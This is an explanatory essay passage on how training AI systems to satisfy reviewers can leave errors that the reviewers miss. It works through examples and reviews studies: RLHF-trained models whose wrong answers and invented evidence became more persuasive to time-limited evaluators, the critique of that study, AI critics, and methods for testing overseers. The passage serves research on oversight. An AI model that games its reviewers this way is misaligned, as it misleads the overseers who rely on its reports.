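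Haste better explains why reviewers missed the references by John Doe, and polish better explains why they missed the forged images. Both probably contribute to most missed errors, because a reviewer with only 20 minutes has to choose what to check and may choose based on how well the paper is written. With a whole afternoon, the same reviewer could recompute the infection rates in the dressing trial, however well it reads.

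AI-written papers also may not yet be polished. TMLR changed its acceptance criteria in August 2026 to require that papers communicate their findings clearly, and complained in its announcement that current AI writing is often roundabout, full of jargon and hard to follow. Such prose could impress a reviewer who mistakes difficulty for depth, as Eriksson's readers seem to have done with the equation. It could also make errors harder to find because the reviewer can't work out what the paper claims.

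An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would plant the same error in a clear, a clumsy and a jargon-filled version of one paper, then randomly assign each reviewer one version and either 20 minutes or three hours to read it. If polish matters only because reviewers are rushed, those with 20 minutes should miss the error more often in the clear version than in the clumsy one, but those with three hours should not. If both groups miss it more often in the clear version, extra time isn't enough to overcome the effect of good writing. The experiment would also need sound papers in the same three styles as a comparison. None of the studies described here did this. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting method could easily produce the versions, but someone would have to check that the planted error had survived.

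## Checking the work of AI systems trained to satisfy a reviewer

A referee sees most authors' papers once or twice. People who rate a language model's answers may see thousands of them, and developers use the ratings to train the model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters mark down one sort of error but not another, this process tends to remove the first sort and leave the second, even if nobody intends this and the raters get no worse at their job.

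### What a reviewer's approval selects for

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 160 are obviously wrong, 40 are subtly wrong and 800 are correct. The reviewer catches 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, and accepts all the correct outputs. The reviewer therefore also accepts 8 obvious errors and 32 subtle ones, so 40 of the 840 accepted outputs, or 4.8 per cent, are wrong.

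The developer now trains the model on this reviewer's verdicts. Suppose it still gets 200 outputs wrong, but all the errors are subtle. The reviewer passes 160 of these, so 16.7 per cent of the 960 accepted outputs are wrong. A nonsense test would not reveal the problem, because the reviewer still scores 95 per cent on it. The reviewer's records would not reveal it either, because rejections have fallen from 160 to 40, which looks like progress.

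Training could also turn out better than that, as in the last row of the table.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Rejected | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Training makes every error subtle | 0 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 16.7% |
| Training corrects the obvious errors | 0 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 3.2% |

More wrong outputs get through than before if training leaves more than 50 subtle errors, and fewer if it leaves less than 50.

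Which of these happens depends largely on whether the model can do the task. Suppose, as a crude model of training, that each round makes each kind of output more or less common in proportion to how often the reviewer passes it. If the model sometimes gets a task right, correct answers become more common relative to wrong ones, but only slowly relative to subtly wrong ones, which the reviewer passes 80 per cent of the time. When the model always gets a task wrong, there are no correct answers to reward, and subtle errors displace obvious ones because they pass 16 times as often. If all 200 failures are on such tasks, 80 per cent of them will be subtle after one round of training and 98 per cent after two.

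So the argument is strongest for work that is beyond the model's ability, and weak for work that the model can already do.

It also doesn't require errors to fall on a single scale from obvious to subtle. Training a model to satisfy Reviewer F, the statistician who ignores the prose, would correct its divisions but leave absurd sentences in the discussion. Training leaves the errors a reviewer doesn't check for, and most reviewers are more likely to miss a wrong denominator than an absurd sentence.

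### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

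Training raised the rate at which people accepted outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share of outputs that were correct. The next table covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
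| Reading questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call this share the false-positive rate, because the evaluator wrongly judges the output to be correct. It equals 100 per cent minus the detection rate. The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in their abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, a wrong output became between 50 and 62 per cent more likely to pass.

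Inattention doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training had removed much of the incoherence from the model's outputs, which is the kind of fault a nonsense hoax tests for. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and people noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The wrong programs also contained fewer of the out-of-range errors that evaluators looked for first.

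### A fault in the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the passage the question was about, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw the passage, but the software cut it so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text didn't contain the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

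They then repaired one of the three set-ups, the one with general preferences. With the full passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun that experiment.

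In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend both choices. They say that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long article either. The second defence reasonably describes many reviewers. But the original paper described neither choice, and a reader who took its experiment as a test of ordinary training would have drawn too strong a conclusion.

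The two results fit the crude picture of training fairly well. Training made wrong answers more persuasive when the model couldn't find the right answer and nobody could check it, but mostly made the answers right when both the model and the checker had the passage. The fit isn't perfect, though, because accuracy stayed near chance when Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model, whereas in the original study it fell. After the repair, 28 per cent of answers were still wrong. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would have found those errors harder to catch than the earlier ones.

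### Reviewers with pay, time and tools

Unlike a tired, unpaid referee, people who check AI output for a living have an employer who can record what they do, give them software and dismiss them if they don't read the output. If hoax papers get into journals mainly because nobody opens them, those failures may reveal very little about these overseers.

The evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors at OpenAI to review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, which is more time than many papers get. Even so, they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT itself or CriticGPT, a model trained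 to find faults. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

The study used two sets of bugs. Contractors planted the first set in ChatGPT's answers and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of mistakes ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. McAleese and colleagues report that the second set was typically easier to spot, which they attribute to someone having already found those bugs.

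Training an AI system to satisfy a reviewer leaves the mistakes that the reviewer doesn't catch. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test overseers on real mistakes, because a collection of known mistakes contains only those that someone caught.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. A person then reviewed each answer the critic had flagged, along with its critique, and in 24 per cent of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters working without a critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers only flagged answers. If the critic had flagged one answer in four, both methods would have found the same number of problems per 100 answers, but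 using the critic would have saved three-quarters of the human work.

The critics also invented bugs. Contractors who started from a critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic did by itself.

### When help from an AI improves checking

Later studies suggest that AI help works best when it gives people something to check instead of a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Working alone with a search engine, the raters were right on 75.1 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while an AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the raters'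 majority verdict.

They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those difficult sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for raters without help. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, reaching up to 86 per cent, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The most accurate arrangement was right on 91.3 per cent of all the sentences. It used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and the majority judgement of raters who saw quotations where it wasn't.

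Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 paid participants four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question a language model. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and its initial answer was right on three questions out of four. Participants who had talked to the model were right 71 per cent of the time, better than their first guesses but slightly worse than if they had accepted the model's initial answer (75 per cent).

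The model was wrong on the fourth question, but participants still ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, or 38 per cent. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 40, participants found the answer by getting the model to contradict itself or by combining its replies to different questions. Those 40 are only 21 per cent of the cases in which the model was wrong, and many of them depended on the model being inconsistent. A model trained to be consistent would give people fewer inconsistencies to find, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

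Showing participants the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when its initial answer was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

AI tools can also perform checks that people skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had opened the papers' code. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have done so, and that if the AI's objection was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. Other comments show that such objections can be hard for the person assessing them to verify. One scientist checked objections with another AI tool, Claude Code. Another thought an objection seemed right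 but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all the code.

### Volume and routine

A paid overseer could still end up working like a tired referee if the work grows faster than the time to check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures this in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review one another's changes. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183 per cent, while the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated of three groups of contributors, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell below 30 per cent.

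These figures don't show that more errors got through. Comments per line can fall because AI-written code is wordier, and some projects may rely on automatic tests instead. Comments also became rarer on changes with no detectable AI use, and when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, the gap in review rates between changes with and without AI use disappeared. The decline may therefore be due as much to the total amount of code as to who wrote it.

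Practice can improve checking. Jain and colleagues went back to their pool of raters after the raters had done more fact-checking, and found that unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate than when they worked alone.

Those raters still saw many errors. In the worked example, training cuts the reviewer's rejections from 16 per cent of outputs to 4 per cent. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, so a reviewer who almost never rejects anything could come to expect correct work, and their detection rate could fall below the 20 per cent that the example holds constant. None of these studies tested this by following the same overseers for long enough while a model trained on their verdicts.

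### What a test of an overseer needs

Testers need more evidence that an overseer engaged with the work than a record of opening the file, because Wen and colleagues' readers used their full time and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. A tester can mix in a few glaring errors as catch trials, record which files the overseer opens and which calculations they run, and have them answer questions about the output under supervision. A record of the separate checks shows whether an overseer missed a wrong rate after recomputing it or never recomputed it.

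The errors should vary in difficulty and in kind, with results reported separately for each level of difficulty. In the very small experiments of *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook programming bugs every time. Detection by four AI models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on bugs that break a professional convention, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the contract requires the actual number of days. A reviewer who doesn't know the convention would see nothing wrong in the code.

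The test has to include sound outputs as well as flawed ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and disagreed with 10 per cent of its correct judgements. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 judgements were wrong, the experts would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 of the 950 correct judgements, so about 81 per cent of their objections would be false.

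An overseer can also notice an error and still accept the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong fixes to software. Claude Haiku 5.5, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong fixes. In 16 of those reviews it had named the defect, but it may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. A test should therefore record separately whether the overseer described the error and whether they rejected the work.

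Planted errors make grading easy, but they can be harder or easier than natural ones, depending on who plants them. McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted bugs that were harder to find than natural ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs planted by an AI were fixed more often than natural ones. The study gave 917 programming students faulty code and told them that it had failed its tests. Of those who first responded to a planted bug by editing the code, 92 per cent fixed it, compared with 63 per cent for natural bugs. The planted bugs were small slips in otherwise correct programs, and repairing them took a median change of four characters, compared with 24 for natural bugs. The study measured repair, not detection, and the AI planted bugs only in programs it had got right, so the result doesn't show that planting made the bugs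 easier. But a test made up of such small slips isn't a substitute for one that uses natural errors.

The most useful natural errors are those that earlier reviewers missed. In the worked example, 32 of the 40 errors that got past the reviewer (80 per cent) were subtle, compared with only 20 per cent of the original errors. One round of training on the reviewer's verdicts produced the same 80 per cent, because it selects errors in the same way. A set of missed errors therefore shows the kind of errors that training on a reviewer's approval is likely to leave. The next table gives the score that a second reviewer with the same detection rates would get on four tests.

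| Errors in the test | Obvious | Subtle | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Natural errors before training | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Errors that an earlier reviewer missed | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Errors after training that makes them all subtle | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The third test comes much closer than the first two to predicting how the reviewer will do on the trained model. The 35 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the two reviewers miss errors independently within each level. If they have the same training and blind spots, the second will do worse.

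To build such a test, somebody has to recheck accepted work much more thoroughly than the first reviewer did, by repeating calculations, opening sources or giving several experts unlimited time. This takes a lot of work, and the test needs many errors. With only five, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent of subtle errors has a 33 per cent chance of catching none and a 26 per cent chance of catching two or more. Measuring that rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 60 errors, and measuring it separately for each of five kinds of error would take 300. Few people could review that many, so a tester would probably have to spread the errors over many overseers and estimate how well the group performs rather than each person.

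The developer would also have to keep the test errors out of training and replace them as the model changes, since errors that got past last year's reviewers may not resemble those that get past this year's. Even then, the set will lack any error that the recheck also missed.
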